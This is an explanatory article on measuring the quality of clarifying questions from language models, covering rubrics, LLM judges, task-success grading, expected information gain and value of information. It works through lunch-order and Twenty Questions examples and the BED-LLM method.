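# Measuring the quality of questions language models ask using information-theoretic criteria

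## What is a clarifying question, and how is its quality graded?

A language model asks a user a clarifying question to find out something it needs for a task. A model planning a trip may have to ask about the budget, and a model repairing software may have to ask which version the user runs. The model is the asker, and the person or model that replies is the answerer. *AM-Bench* (2026), which tests AI agents (models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser) on incomplete instructions, counts only explicit requests for information or permission as clarification, so it excludes an agent's checks of its own work or a tool's output.

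A good clarifying question can prevent a wrong result, while a poor one wastes the user's time. Developers who want models to ask more good questions need a way to tell the two apart. They can have people or another model grade the question, look at how the task turned out, or calculate a score from probabilities. The calculated scores come from information theory (the mathematics of uncertainty) and decision theory (the study of choices whose results are uncertain).

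### Why requests leave things out

People rarely write down everything a model needs. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) cites an experiment in which annotators received complete instructions to convey through a chat interface, but conveyed them in full only 34% of the time. Ordinary users have a harder task because they don't start with complete instructions.

*How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) collected two weeks of conversations between three junior researchers and a "deep research" agent, a model that searches the literature and writes a long report. It compared the first and last versions of each query that a researcher reworded after seeing an answer. In 176 of 203 pairs, the last version contained information that the first did not. In 45% of these 176 pairs, the first version lacked limits of scope, such as a period or a population. It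 lacked precise technical terms in 37% and preferences about the answer in 33%. Three people are a small sample, and the count excludes queries that nobody reworded, so the figures are better evidence of what people leave out than of how often they do it.

Some users don't have a clear idea of what they want, or lack the vocabulary to say it. Others can't tell what information the model is missing. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, add that people who write instructions for models expect common sense to fill the gaps, and that some requirements matter only in special cases. For example, a travel assistant needs to mention visas only for trips abroad, so a developer who tests it on domestic trips won't notice that the instructions omit this requirement.

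Models often meet requirements that users leave unstated. Yang and colleagues tested three models from 2024 and early 2025 on 60 plausible requirements, and in 41.1% of cases a model met an unstated requirement at least 98% of the time. The share was 70.7% for formatting requirements and 22.9% for requirements that apply only under some condition. A gap in a request is therefore not enough reason to ask. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from complete tasks and ran agents several times on the incomplete versions. They call a gap "benign" if the agents reliably fill it and "outcome-critical" if every run fails. Of the 100 software-repair tasks they kept, 35 had benign gaps, 31 had outcome-critical gaps, and 34 had results that varied from run to run. Asking about a benign gap takes up the user's attention without changing the outcome.

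Many models make the opposite mistake and ask too little. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) gave ten models, none newer than GPT-4.1, trivia questions with more than one valid answer. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most of the models said yes 60 to 80% of the time, though they also said yes to many clear questions. When just given the question to answer, the model that asked for clarification most often did so only about 5% of the time. The deep research agents that Wen and colleagues tested, including GPT-5.4, mostly showed no sign of noticing that something was missing. Their reports stayed faithful to the cited sources but covered less of what the user wanted to know.

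### Ambiguity and underspecification

A request can fall short by being ambiguous or underspecified. An ambiguous request has several readings, each with a complete answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 film. An underspecified request omits a fact without which the problem has no solution. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives the example of Janet, who had some eggs and ate one, and asks how many she has now. This question has only one reading, but it can't be answered without knowing how many eggs she started with.

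According to Li and colleagues, ambiguity arises when a model turns the words of a request into a problem with variables, constraints and a target, and underspecification arises when the model then tries to solve that problem. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* that underspecification is harder to detect. The words of an ambiguous request contain its competing readings, but nothing in an underspecified request shows that a fact is missing, so a model can assume a value without saying so and answer with confidence.

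Papers use these terms differently. *AM-Bench* uses "missingness" for what others call underspecification, and Yang and colleagues define underspecification broadly enough to include the snake example as well. Some requests are also hard to classify. Pu and colleagues put "Book a reasonable flight" under missing information because the budget is absent, but it could equally be called ambiguous because "reasonable" has several meanings. The distinction still matters for grading. In Janet's case, the only right question is how many eggs she had at the start, and a grader can check the asker's choice against a key. When a request is ambiguous or depends on taste, several questions may be good, and there is no key.

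### Four ways of grading

The most familiar method is a rubric, a written list of qualities on which people mark the question. *AGENT-CQ* (Siro, Yuan and colleagues, 2026), a study of conversational search engines, lists seven: whether the question seeks information missing from the request, stays on topic, is specific, is useful, is clear and avoids needless technical terms, plus its overall quality. The marker needs only the request and the question, so a rubric suits any subject. Marking is slow, however, so Siro and colleagues had their 30 human markers rank five questions from most to least helpful instead of giving the seven scores. Marking usefulness is also difficult because the marker has to imagine the user's answer and judge whether it would improve the reply.

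A rubric can also be a checklist of the missing facts. *When and What to Ask* (Zhao, Fang and Cheng, 2026) starts from a complete exam question about a 65-year-old man with diabetes, hypertension and acute chest pain, and cuts it down to a patient with chest pain. The rubric lists the removed facts, including the age, the medical history and the sudden onset. The paper measures how often the asker obtains every item before answering, how often it keeps asking after it has them all, and separately how often the final answer is right. Such a checklist is more exact than criteria like "useful" or "specific", but its writer needs the complete request. That makes it easy to write for a test built by deleting facts, but impossible for a real user, whose complete request nobody has seen.

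An LLM judge is a language model that a developer prompts to grade questions, with or without a rubric. It can mark thousands of questions in the time a person needs for a few, which matters when a developer wants a grade for every question a model asks in training. In *SpeakRL* (2025), the judge receives the conversation so far and the question, along with a list of criteria such as relevance, precision and specificity. It outputs a single digit, 1 for a high-quality question and 0 for a poor one or none. Because the judge is instructed not to explain its grade, a developer who disagrees with a 0 cannot tell which criterion the question failed. In *A Tri-Agent Framework for Evaluating and Aligning Question Clarification Capabilities* (2026), the judge receives the whole dialogue and the complete request the user had in mind, and gives separate marks for the relevance of the questions, their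 clarity and the success of the task.

A grader can also judge a question by how well the task goes afterwards. This requires a task with a checkable result, a person or model to answer the question, and a model to finish the work. Pu and colleagues ran agents on their shortened tasks with and without a tool for asking a simulated user, a language model that has the deleted details. On one set of tool-use tasks with one detail missing, Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded in 60.5% of cases without asking, and being able to ask added 13.2 percentage points. With two details missing, it succeeded in 38.7% without asking, and being able to ask added 41.9 points. Pu and colleagues also divide the gain by the number of questions, so that an agent doesn't score higher just by asking more of them.

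Users ultimately care about task success, but it is a misleading grade for a question because a model may guess right without asking. Huang and colleagues gave a mid-sized model only the opening information from medical multiple-choice cases in a test called MediQ and did not let it ask questions. It still answered 69%, 60% and 58% of cases correctly on the test's three parts, compared with 91%, 88% and 86% when it had the full record. A model could therefore score respectably while asking useless questions. Comparing the result with a run in which the model asks no questions, as Pu and colleagues do, removes this error.

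A model can still ask good questions and then reason badly. Huang and colleagues gave different models the same completed Twenty Questions dialogues and had each name the hidden object. Some models did so far more reliably than others. Models that solve problems well may also struggle to identify what they need to ask. The models Huang and colleagues tested could solve logic puzzles when given all the facts, but when two facts were missing, none identified exactly the right pair more than 40% of the time. Huang and colleagues therefore record "final sufficiency", which is whether the facts a model has collected determine the answer, regardless of whether the model then answers correctly. This measures asking separately from answering, but it requires a problem whose rules are fully known.

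The answerer can distort the result too. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, warn that an overly helpful simulated user reveals the goal even in reply to a generic question, which then gets credit for information it didn't ask for. Success is also measured only once per task, so if the asker put five questions, the result does not show which of them helped.

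A score calculated from probabilities grades a question by what its answer is expected to change. The grader must list what the user might want, assign each possibility a probability, and estimate how the user would answer in each case. To reflect results as well as uncertainty, the score also needs a value for each outcome. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) use language models to propose possible intents, assign them probabilities, simulate the user's answers and rate the results. The user sets the penalty for asking, and the score can be calculated before the user answers. Deng and colleagues calculate their score afterwards, from how much more probable the user's true goal has become, so they must know that goal. The accuracy of both scores depends on their inputs. A rude or confusing question scores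 no lower unless the estimated answers or the penalty for asking take the rudeness or confusion into account.

### Hypotheses, beliefs and entropy

A hypothesis is one possible state of what the asker wants to learn, such as a hidden object, an intent or a set of preferences. Tang and colleagues propose that each reading in a sound list, written out in full, should have exactly one answer, and that this answer should be valid for the original request. "Who voiced Mowgli in the 1967 film?" has one answer but fails the test because the user asked about the snake. Two wordings that lead to the same answer count as one reading. The list also depends on the model, because a model with no information about the 1967 film can give only one answer and has no second reading to ask about.

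A belief gives each hypothesis a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. The belief before an answer is the prior, and the belief after it is the posterior. To compute the posterior from the prior, the asker needs an answer model, which is the assumed probability of each answer under each hypothesis. The update raises the probability of hypotheses under which the actual answer was likely and lowers the probability of the others. People sometimes mishear, change their minds or do not know the answer, and an answer model can allow for this by giving unexpected answers a small probability instead of zero.

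Entropy is the amount of uncertainty in a belief, measured in bits. Two equally likely hypotheses have an entropy of 1 bit, which one yes-or-no answer can remove. Four have 2 bits, since one answer can cut four to two and another can cut two to one. Each further doubling adds 1 bit. An uneven belief has less entropy than an even one over the same hypotheses. If one of four hypotheses has a probability of 97% and the others 1% each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits. When the asker is certain, it is zero. Entropy depends only on the probabilities, so four equally likely medical conditions have the same entropy as four equally likely napkin colours, regardless of how much the answer matters.

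### A lunch order

For example, an assistant might be ordering lunch for a customer who is equally likely to be any of four people, A, B, C or D. The standard dish satisfies A, B and C, but not D, who has a nut allergy. The nut-free dish satisfies only D. An order scores 1 if it satisfies the customer and 0 otherwise, which understates the danger to D but keeps the arithmetic simple. The assistant can ask "Eating in or taking away?" or "Are you allergic to nuts?", and the customer answers truthfully.

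| Customer | Prior probability | Dish that satisfies | Eating in or taking away? | Allergic to nuts? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | Standard | Eating in | No |
| B | 1/4 | Standard | Eating in | No |
| C | 1/4 | Standard | Taking away | No |
| D | 1/4 | Nut-free | Taking away | Yes |

The four customers are the hypotheses, the second column gives the prior, which has an entropy of 2 bits, and the last two columns give the answer model. The question about eating in divides the customers into two pairs, and the question about nuts separates D from the other three. The same dish suits A, B and C, so they would become one hypothesis if the assistant merged hypotheses that call for the same response, as Tang and colleagues merge readings with the same answer. The example keeps them separate because an asker that lists possible customers may not know in advance which of their differences affect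 the order.

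## What do expected information gain and value of information measure?

Expected information gain (EIG) is how much a question should reduce entropy on average. Value of information (VoI) is how much it should improve the asker's next decision on average. The asker can calculate both before the user replies by averaging over the possible answers. The two scores can give opposite rankings of the same questions, as they do in the lunch order example.

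### Expected information gain

Lindley's *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* (1956) used Claude Shannon's work on information to score experiments whose purpose is "not to reach decisions but rather to gain knowledge about the world". The same score applies to a clarifying question if we treat the question as the experiment and the user's reply as its outcome. *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* (Rainforth, Foster and colleagues, 2023) reviews the methods that grew out of this idea and describes expected information gain (EIG) as the most common criterion and usually the best performer.

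Write h for a hypothesis, a for an answer and p for a probability. The entropy of the prior is

H(h) = −Σₕ p(h) log₂ p(h)

where Σₕ means a sum over all hypotheses. Each of the four customers contributes 1/4 × 2, which gives the 2 bits mentioned earlier. To score a question, the asker works out the posterior that each possible answer would produce and takes the entropy of each posterior. It then averages these entropies, giving more weight to the more probable answers. EIG is the prior entropy minus this average:

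EIG = H(h) − Σₐ p(a) H(h | a)

Either answer to "Eating in or taking away?" leaves two equally likely customers, so 1 bit of uncertainty remains and EIG is 2 − 1 = 1 bit. A "yes" to "Are you allergic to nuts?" identifies D and leaves 0 bits, but it has a probability of only 1/4. A "no" leaves three customers and log₂ 3 = 1.585 bits. The average remaining uncertainty is therefore 3/4 × 1.585 = 1.189 bits, and EIG is 0.811 bits. "Which of the four are you?" always leaves 0 bits, so its EIG is 2 bits.

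The same number comes out of a formula that starts from the answers:

EIG = H(a) − Σₕ p(h) H(a | h)

Here H(a) is the asker's uncertainty about what the user will say, and H(a | h) is the uncertainty that would remain if the asker knew h to be true. In the lunch example, each customer has one true answer and gives it, so H(a | h) is zero and the EIG of a question is the entropy of its answer. A "yes" with probability 1/4 and a "no" with probability 3/4 have an entropy of 0.811 bits, which matches the earlier result for the question about nuts.

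To see why the formulas agree, write p(h, a) for the probability that h is true and the user answers a. Summing p(h, a) over the answers gives p(h), so both entropies in the original formula can become sums over all pairs of a hypothesis and an answer. Collecting the terms gives

EIG = Σₕ Σₐ p(h, a) log₂ [p(h | a) / p(h)]

Since p(h, a) equals both p(a) p(h | a) and p(h) p(a | h), the fraction p(h | a) / p(h) equals p(a | h) / p(a). Substituting the second fraction into the sum and splitting the logarithm into two terms gives the formula that starts from the answers. Information theorists call this quantity the mutual information between the hypothesis and the answer.

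The formula that starts from the answers shows why a good question needs more than an unpredictable reply. *BED-LLM* (Choudhury, Williamson and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person. The asker can't predict whether the person is European, so the answer has an entropy of 0.97 bits. Knowing who the person was would leave only 0.17 bits, so EIG is 0.80 bits. Whether the person prefers thrash metal to death metal is almost as unpredictable, at 0.89 bits, but 0.88 bits would remain even if the asker knew the person's name, so EIG is only 0.01 bits. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019), in which robots learn what people want by offering them choices, adds that the subtracted term, the entropy that remains, reflects how hard a question is to answer. It is small when people know their own answer, whatever their tastes are.

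### Value of information and net value

To calculate VoI, the asker also needs a list of the actions open to it and a utility, which is a number for how good each action is under each hypothesis. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues trace the idea to Ronald Howard's *Information Value Theory* (1966) and to *Applied Statistical Decision Theory* (1961) by Howard Raiffa and Robert Schlaifer. Raiffa and Schlaifer's name for it, according to DeGroot, in *Changes in Utility as Information*, was the expected value of sample information. With x for an action and U(x, h) for its utility when h is true,

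VoI = Σₐ p(a) maxₓ Σₕ p(h | a) U(x, h) − maxₓ Σₕ p(h) U(x, h)

The part before the minus sign is the expected result if the asker hears the answer and then picks the best action. The part after it is the expected result if the asker has to pick without hearing the answer.

Without asking, the assistant should order the standard dish, which satisfies the customer with probability 0.75. If the customer is eating in, the standard dish is certain to be right. If the customer is taking away, C and D are equally likely, and either dish has a 0.5 chance of being right. The expected result is still 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, so the VoI is 0. The question about nuts always identifies the right dish, which raises the expected result to 1 and gives a VoI of 0.25. "Which of the four are you?" has more than twice the EIG of the question about nuts, but its VoI is also 0.25 because the extra information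 only separates customers who want the same dish.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues define "VoI" differently, as the whole expected result after the answer, which would be 1 for the question about nuts and 0.75 for the one about eating in. They then compare it with the result of acting immediately, which leads to the same decision.

Net value is VoI minus the cost of asking and answering. Suppose each of the two original questions costs 0.05, and "Which of the four are you?" costs 0.10 because the customer has to give a name. The net values are then −0.05 for the question about eating in, 0.20 for the question about nuts and 0.15 for the question about identity, so the assistant should ask about nuts. If every question cost more than 0.25, the assistant should order without asking.

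This subtraction requires the cost and the utility to be in the same unit. For VoI, the customer only has to judge how much bother a better lunch is worth. Bıyık and colleagues instead subtract a cost from EIG to account for things such as the time a person needs to answer, so someone has to decide how many bits one minute of that time is worth.

VoI also depends on how much is at stake, while EIG does not. Suppose that serving nuts to D scores −9 instead of 0. If the assistant can't ask, it should now order the nut-free dish, for an expected score of 0.25. Asking about nuts still raises the expected score to 1, so its VoI is now 0.75. The VoI of asking about eating in rises from 0 to 0.5, because a customer who is eating in can't be D and can safely have the standard dish. The EIG of every question is unchanged.

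A model can also learn what a user wants by acting and being corrected, which makes asking less valuable. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues allow for such corrections. Suppose D merely dislikes nuts and can exchange the standard dish for the nut-free one, which lowers the result by 0.2. Ordering the standard dish without asking now has an expected result of 0.75 × 1 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.95. The answer to the question about nuts can add only 0.05, so if asking lowers the result by 0.05, it is no better than waiting for a complaint. If D has an allergy, a correction may come too late.

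### Wrong answers

Suppose now that the customer gives the wrong answer, or the assistant mishears it, 10% of the time. Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025), in *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, give a formula for yes-or-no questions of this kind, which they use in a version of the game Battleship. If the true answer is "yes" with probability p and the error rate is e, then

EIG = H₂(e + (1 − 2e)p) − H₂(e)

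where H₂(p) is the entropy of an event that happens with probability p. The formula takes the entropy of the reply the asker will hear and subtracts the part that comes from errors. The assistant still hears "eating in" half the time, so the reply has 1 bit of entropy, but errors account for 0.469 bits and EIG falls from 1 bit to 0.531. At this error rate no yes-or-no question can score higher. For the question about nuts, the assistant hears "yes" 30% of the time, and EIG falls from 0.811 to 0.412 bits.

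The VoI of the question about nuts falls from 0.25 to 0.15. After a "yes", there is a 75% probability that the customer is D, so the nut-free dish is the better choice. After a "no", the standard dish is right 96% of the time. The expected result is 0.90, compared with 0.75 without asking. If the error rate rises to 25%, the probability of D after a "yes" is only 50%, so acting on the answer is no better than ignoring it. The VoI is then 0, but the EIG is still 0.143 bits because the answer shifts the assistant's belief, though not far enough to make another dish the better order.

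### Why free information cannot lower expected utility

A free answer can't worsen the expected result for an asker that updates its belief correctly. The asker could ignore the answer and take the action it would have taken anyway, so choosing the best action after each answer must do at least as well on average.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give a short proof of this. Under correct updating, the posteriors average to the prior. In the lunch example, the probability of D becomes 0 after a "no" and 1 after a "yes", and the average is 3/4 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 1/4, the original probability. The expected utility of any fixed action is therefore also unchanged on average. The asker gains when different actions are best after different answers, because it can then switch actions. If one action is best after every answer, the VoI is zero.

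This result holds on average, but a particular answer can leave the asker less certain. The earlier belief, with 97% on one hypothesis and 1% on each of three others, had an entropy of only 0.24 bits. If an answer rules out the most likely hypothesis, the other three remain equally likely and entropy rises to 1.58 bits. The realized information gain, calculated as the fall in entropy, is therefore −1.34 bits. The asker has still learned something important, because it was about to act on a false hypothesis.

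DeGroot argues that such an answer should count as informative, and proposes a measure that can't be negative. It takes the posterior as correct and asks how much better the best action now is than the action the asker would have taken before. Averaged over the answers, it equals VoI. For an asker whose task is to report probabilities and who earns the logarithm of the probability it gave to the truth, the measure becomes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from prior to posterior:

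KL = Σₕ p(h | a) log₂ [p(h | a) / p(h)]

The KL divergence is 5.06 bits for the answer that ruled out the favourite. Averaged over the possible answers, it equals EIG, because weighting the formula by p(a) and summing over answers gives the earlier sum over pairs. The fall in entropy has the same average, so either measure can be used to score a question before the answer arrives. A grader who scores questions afterwards has to choose between them, because the two can differ for a particular answer.

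The guarantee also depends on a correct answer model. If the assistant trusts every reply about nuts when 40% are wrong, it will order the right dish 60% of the time, compared with 75% if it hadn't asked. An assistant that knew the error rate would have ignored the reply. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also assume that a question changes nothing except what the asker knows, so the guarantee doesn't cover a question that uses up the time for the task.

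Language models raise another difficulty because they write new candidate replies after each answer instead of choosing from a fixed list of actions, and all of the candidates may be poor. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues give an upper limit on the expected loss. Suppose utilities lie between 0 and 1, and each candidate has at least a 50% chance of being within 0.05 of the best possible reply. If the model picks the best of five independent candidates, its expected shortfall is at most 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.08. With a single candidate, the limit is 0.525. Even ignoring the burden of asking, an answer is certain to help on average only if it improves the best possible result by more than this limit.

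### When EIG is a kind of VoI

Suppose the assistant reports a probability for each customer instead of ordering a dish, and its reward is the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one. The reward is log₂ 1/4 = −2 if that probability was 1/4, −1 if it was 1/2, and 0 if it was 1. The assistant maximizes its expected reward by reporting its actual belief, and the expected reward is then minus the entropy of that belief. Asking about eating in raises the expected reward from −2 to −1, so its VoI is 1, the same as its EIG in bits. Asking about nuts raises it from −2 to −1.189, so its VoI is 0.811.

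Bernardo (1979), in *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, showed that maximizing expected information is a special case of maximizing expected utility. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use this fact to turn their VoI method into an EIG method by replacing the task reward with the logarithm of the probability the asker assigns to the true intent. If asking also carries no penalty and acting brings no information, the difference in value between asking and acting equals EIG.

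Bernardo's result supports using EIG when nobody knows how the information will be used. A blog post about the paper, also titled *Expected Information as Expected Utility*, explains that a scientist usually can't assign a utility to a result in advance, but can still try to report an accurate probability distribution. This argument is weaker for an assistant about to order lunch, since it knows what it will do with the answer.

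DeGroot shows that other measures of uncertainty also correspond to tasks. Variance, for example, is the right measure for an asker that must estimate a number and is penalized by the square of its error. Rossa, Phillips and Rainforth (2026), in *Action-BED*, prove a general version for whole sequences of questions. Any measure based on a scoring rule that makes honest reporting optimal corresponds to at least one task, and any task leads to at least one such measure. A developer who uses EIG has therefore also chosen a utility, the logarithmic reward, which gives the assistant as much credit for telling A from B as for telling C from D.

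A developer can also bring EIG closer to VoI by changing the hypotheses. Rainforth and colleagues note that EIG can be measured for almost any quantity, including future predictions, and can leave out unknowns that don't matter in themselves. If the hypotheses are the two suitable dishes, the prior is 3/4 for standard and 1/4 for nut-free, with an entropy of 0.811 bits. Asking about nuts removes all of this uncertainty. Asking about eating in leaves 0 bits half the time and 1 bit half the time, so its EIG is 0.311 bits. EIG now ranks the question about nuts higher, as VoI does. The question about eating in still has a positive EIG because the answer changes the assistant's confidence about the dish, even though it doesn't change which dish is ordered.

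Some comparisons between questions come out the same for every utility. Anyone who knows which of the four customers is at the counter can work out the answers to both of the other questions. DeGroot cites a theorem that if one observation contains all the information in another, its expected value is at least as high for every utility and every prior. So before costs, "Which of the four are you?" never scores below the others on EIG or VoI. The answers about nuts and about eating in don't determine each other, so the ranking of these two questions can depend on the utility.

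### Related criteria

Researchers also use several other scores. The table applies some of them to the lunch example, with truthful answers and no costs.

| Score | Eating in or taking away? | Allergic to nuts? | Which of the four are you? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EIG about the customer (bits) | 1 | 0.811 | 2 |
| EIG about the dish (bits) | 0.311 | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| VoI | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Probability gain | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
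| Volume removal | 0.5 | 0.375 | 0.75 |
| Worst-case fall in entropy (bits) | 1 | 0.415 | 2 |

Probability gain is the expected increase in the probability of the most likely hypothesis. DeGroot's analysis shows that it equals the VoI for an asker that must name one hypothesis and scores 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise. Asking about eating in always raises the highest probability from 1/4 to 1/2. Asking about nuts raises it to either 1/3 or 1, with an expected value of 1/2, so the two questions have the same probability gain. Probability gain is zero if the same hypothesis remains the most likely after every answer, even if an answer would rule out most of the others.

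Volume removal is the share of the belief that an answer is expected to eliminate. When each hypothesis allows only one answer, it is the expected total probability of the hypotheses that the asker can discard. "Eating in" and "taking away" each eliminate half. A "no" about nuts eliminates 1/4 and a "yes" eliminates 3/4, for a probability-weighted average of 0.375. Like EIG, volume removal is highest for even splits, whether or not the two halves call for different actions.

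Bıyık and colleagues found a flaw in volume removal when people's answers are uncertain. Its score, 1 − Σₐ p(a)², depends only on how probable each answer is overall. If a robot shows a person the same movement twice and asks which is better, the person picks either with probability 1/2, and the score reaches 0.5, the maximum for two options. The robot learns nothing from the reply. EIG gives this question 1 − 1 = 0 bits because it subtracts the uncertainty that remains when the person's tastes are known. A less extreme case is asking whether the robot should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The question splits the range of possible speeds in half, but the person can't tell the options apart. Volume removal has often worked in practice, which Bıyık and colleagues attribute to search methods that settle on other questions before finding the useless one with the highest score.

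Worst-case reduction measures only how much the least helpful answer lowers entropy. For the question about nuts, that answer is "no", which lowers entropy by 0.415 bits, while either answer to the question about eating in lowers it by 1 bit. An asker with a strict limit on questions might prefer this criterion because it guarantees some progress each time. However, it doesn't count the benefit of a "yes" that would settle the matter at once.

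D-optimality and A-optimality apply to numbers on a scale, such as how much weight a traveller puts on price and comfort. Both use the Fisher information matrix, which describes how precisely an answer would let the asker estimate each number. D-optimality maximizes the matrix's determinant, which shrinks the overall region of plausible values. A-optimality minimizes the trace (the sum of the diagonal entries) of the matrix's inverse, which lowers the total variance of the estimates. Other versions apply the determinant and the trace to the posterior variances.

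Suppose the asker's beliefs about the two weights are independent and bell-shaped, with a variance of 4 for price and 1 for comfort. A question about price would cut the price variance to 2, and a question about comfort would cut the comfort variance to 0.25. The determinant is the product of the variances, which is 2 after the price question and 1 after the comfort question, so the comfort question is better under D-optimality. It also has the higher EIG, at 1 bit compared with 0.5 bits for the price question. The sum of the variances is 3 after the price question and 4.25 after the comfort question, so the price question is better under A-optimality. If the asker measures comfort in units ten times smaller, the comfort variance becomes 100 before the comfort question and 25 after it. The sums are then 102 after the price question and 29 after the comfort question, so the comfort question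 becomes better under A-optimality, although nothing about the traveller has changed.

Rainforth and colleagues criticize criteria based on the Fisher matrix because many of them depend on the choice of units or parameters. Except in special cases such as linear models with normally distributed errors, the matrix also depends on the true values that the asker is trying to learn, so the asker has to guess them or average over its prior.

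### Choosing one question or planning several

Users often have to answer more than one question. The simplest method is to pick the question with the highest score, update the belief after the answer, and repeat. Rainforth and colleagues call this approach myopic because it ignores how the current question affects what later questions can add.

The total information from a series of questions is the sum of the expected gains at each step, but picking the largest gain each time doesn't always give the largest total. Suppose an assistant needs six independent yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 bit, and can send the user two of three forms. The first form covers facts 1 to 3, the second covers facts 4 to 6, and the third covers facts 2 to 5. The third has the highest EIG, at 4 bits, but either of the other forms would then add only one new fact, for a total of 5 bits. Sending the first two forms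 instead gives all 6 bits.

For EIG, the loss is limited under certain conditions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that picking the best question each time obtains at least 90% of the information in the best sequence, if the asker can use about 2.3 times as many questions. The proof relies on diminishing returns, meaning that a question adds less when others have already been asked. But it treats the questions as a fixed set and doesn't show that returns also diminish when each question depends on earlier answers.

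VoI doesn't have diminishing returns, so looking only one step ahead can work poorly. Suppose an assistant is buying a train ticket for Saturday or Sunday, in the morning or the evening, and all four combinations are equally likely. A ticket for the right train is worth 1, a ticket for the wrong train is worth 0, and a flexible ticket is worth 0.6. If the assistant learns only the day, a ticket for a particular train has a 0.5 chance of being right, so the flexible ticket is still better. The same is true if it learns only the time of day. Each question alone therefore has a VoI of 0, but together they raise the result from 0.6 to 1. If asking each question reduces the result by 0.05, an assistant that looks one step ahead asks neither and misses a net gain of 0.3. Each question has an EIG of 1 bit, so an assistant that uses EIG may do better here, because EIG includes information that doesn't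 yet change the decision.

The same difference affects when to stop asking questions. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a robot scoring questions by EIG minus cost should stop exactly when every available question scores below zero. Applying this rule to VoI would stop the ticket assistant before its first question. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues list as a limitation that their method looks only one step ahead.

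Planning further ahead takes much more computation because the number of possible conversations multiplies with each question and answer. Grand and colleagues note that the general planning problem is PSPACE-hard, and nobody has an efficient general method for problems that hard. They combine the two scores instead. Their player picks the question with the highest EIG, then estimates its chance of hitting a ship on the next shot if it asks that question. It asks only if this chance, after an optional discount for the delay, is higher than its chance of a hit if it shoots now.

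Another approach is to plan in advance. Rainforth and colleagues describe methods that train a neural network on simulated experiments to choose each question based on the answers so far. The training maximizes the total EIG of the sequence, so the network can choose a question with a lower immediate gain if it leads to better ones. In the experiments they review, such networks chose better designs than step-by-step selection and needed very little computing time once trained. Rossa and colleagues train one network to choose the questions and another to choose the final action, minimizing the expected loss from that action. This would let the ticket assistant learn to ask about both the day and the time. Both methods need a simulator that produces realistic answers before the first real user arrives.

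## How is the score calculated for a question asked in ordinary language?

In the lunch example, the assistant had a list of four customers, a probability for each, and a table of how each would answer. An asker talking to a real user has none of these. Nobody can list every taste in films a person might have, and a user can word a reply in countless ways. Someone has to construct the hypotheses, the belief and the answer model before applying the formulas, and the quality of the score depends on how well they are constructed.

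### BED-LLM step by step

BED-LLM, the method of Choudhury and colleagues, takes all three inputs from a language model. In their example, a game of Twenty Questions about a famous person, the asker has already learned that the person is male and was born in the 20th century, and needs a third question.

The asker starts by prompting the model to list people who fit both answers, varying the features that the answers leave open. The model writes the whole list in one go, so it can take account of the names it has already given. The experiments with this game aimed for at least 15 names and used a high temperature, which makes the model's choice of words more random.

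Some names on the list will contradict earlier answers, so the model checks each name against each earlier question. For Rosa Parks, it would estimate the probability of a "yes" to "Is this person male?" If the answer the user gave has a probability below 0.2, the asker drops the name. This threshold removes clear contradictions but keeps names the model is unsure about. Names from the previous turn stay on the list if they also fit the newest answer. If too few names remain, the asker generates more, for up to three rounds. Every surviving name then gets the same probability. With 15 names, each gets 1/15, and the belief has an entropy of 3.9 bits.

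Next, the model proposes 15 candidate questions. In Twenty Questions, its prompt includes the list of names and an instruction to split them into groups of roughly equal size. When the task is to learn someone's taste in films, the prompt omits the hypotheses, because the model might otherwise write questions that separate a few sampled descriptions but reveal little about real people. The score only ranks the candidates, so if all 15 are poor, the top-ranked one will be too.

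The answer model comes from asking the language model how each person on the list would answer each question, which makes 225 pairs for 15 names and 15 questions. Each question has a few fixed answers, such as "yes" and "no", so the asker can read the probability of each answer from the numbers the model computes before it picks a word. This is more precise than sampling replies, because each reply is only a "yes" or a "no" and it would take many to estimate that "yes" has a probability of, for example, 70%.

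The prompt for these probabilities contains the name and the question but not the earlier conversation. Knowing who the person is should be enough to predict the answer, and extra text might distort the prediction. Leaving the conversation out gave a higher success rate in 13 of 15 comparisons. Choudhury and colleagues recommend including the conversation when the hypothesis is narrower, such as the answer to one question, because that hypothesis doesn't contain everything the asker has learned.

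The asker now has what it needs for the EIG formula that starts from the answers. For N sampled hypotheses h₁ to h_N, the estimate is

EIG ≈ H(p̄) − (1/N) Σₙ H(a | hₙ), with p̄(a) = (1/N) Σₙ p(a | hₙ)

Here p̄ is the average of the answer probabilities over the sampled hypotheses. Suppose there are only four names, and the model gives "yes" a probability of 95% for two of them and 5% for the other two. The average is 50%, which has an entropy of 1 bit. The entropy of the answer given any one name is 0.286 bits, so the estimated EIG is 1 − 0.286 = 0.714 bits.

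Choudhury and colleagues give illustrative numbers for five candidate questions in the game about the famous man:

| Question | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Average entropy if the name is known (bits) | EIG (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Born in Antarctica? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| Born in the 19th century? | about 0 | about 0 | about 0 |
| An artist? | 0.56 | 0.41 | 0.15 |
| European? | 0.97 | 0.17 | 0.80 |
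| Prefers thrash metal to death metal? | 0.89 | 0.88 | 0.01 |

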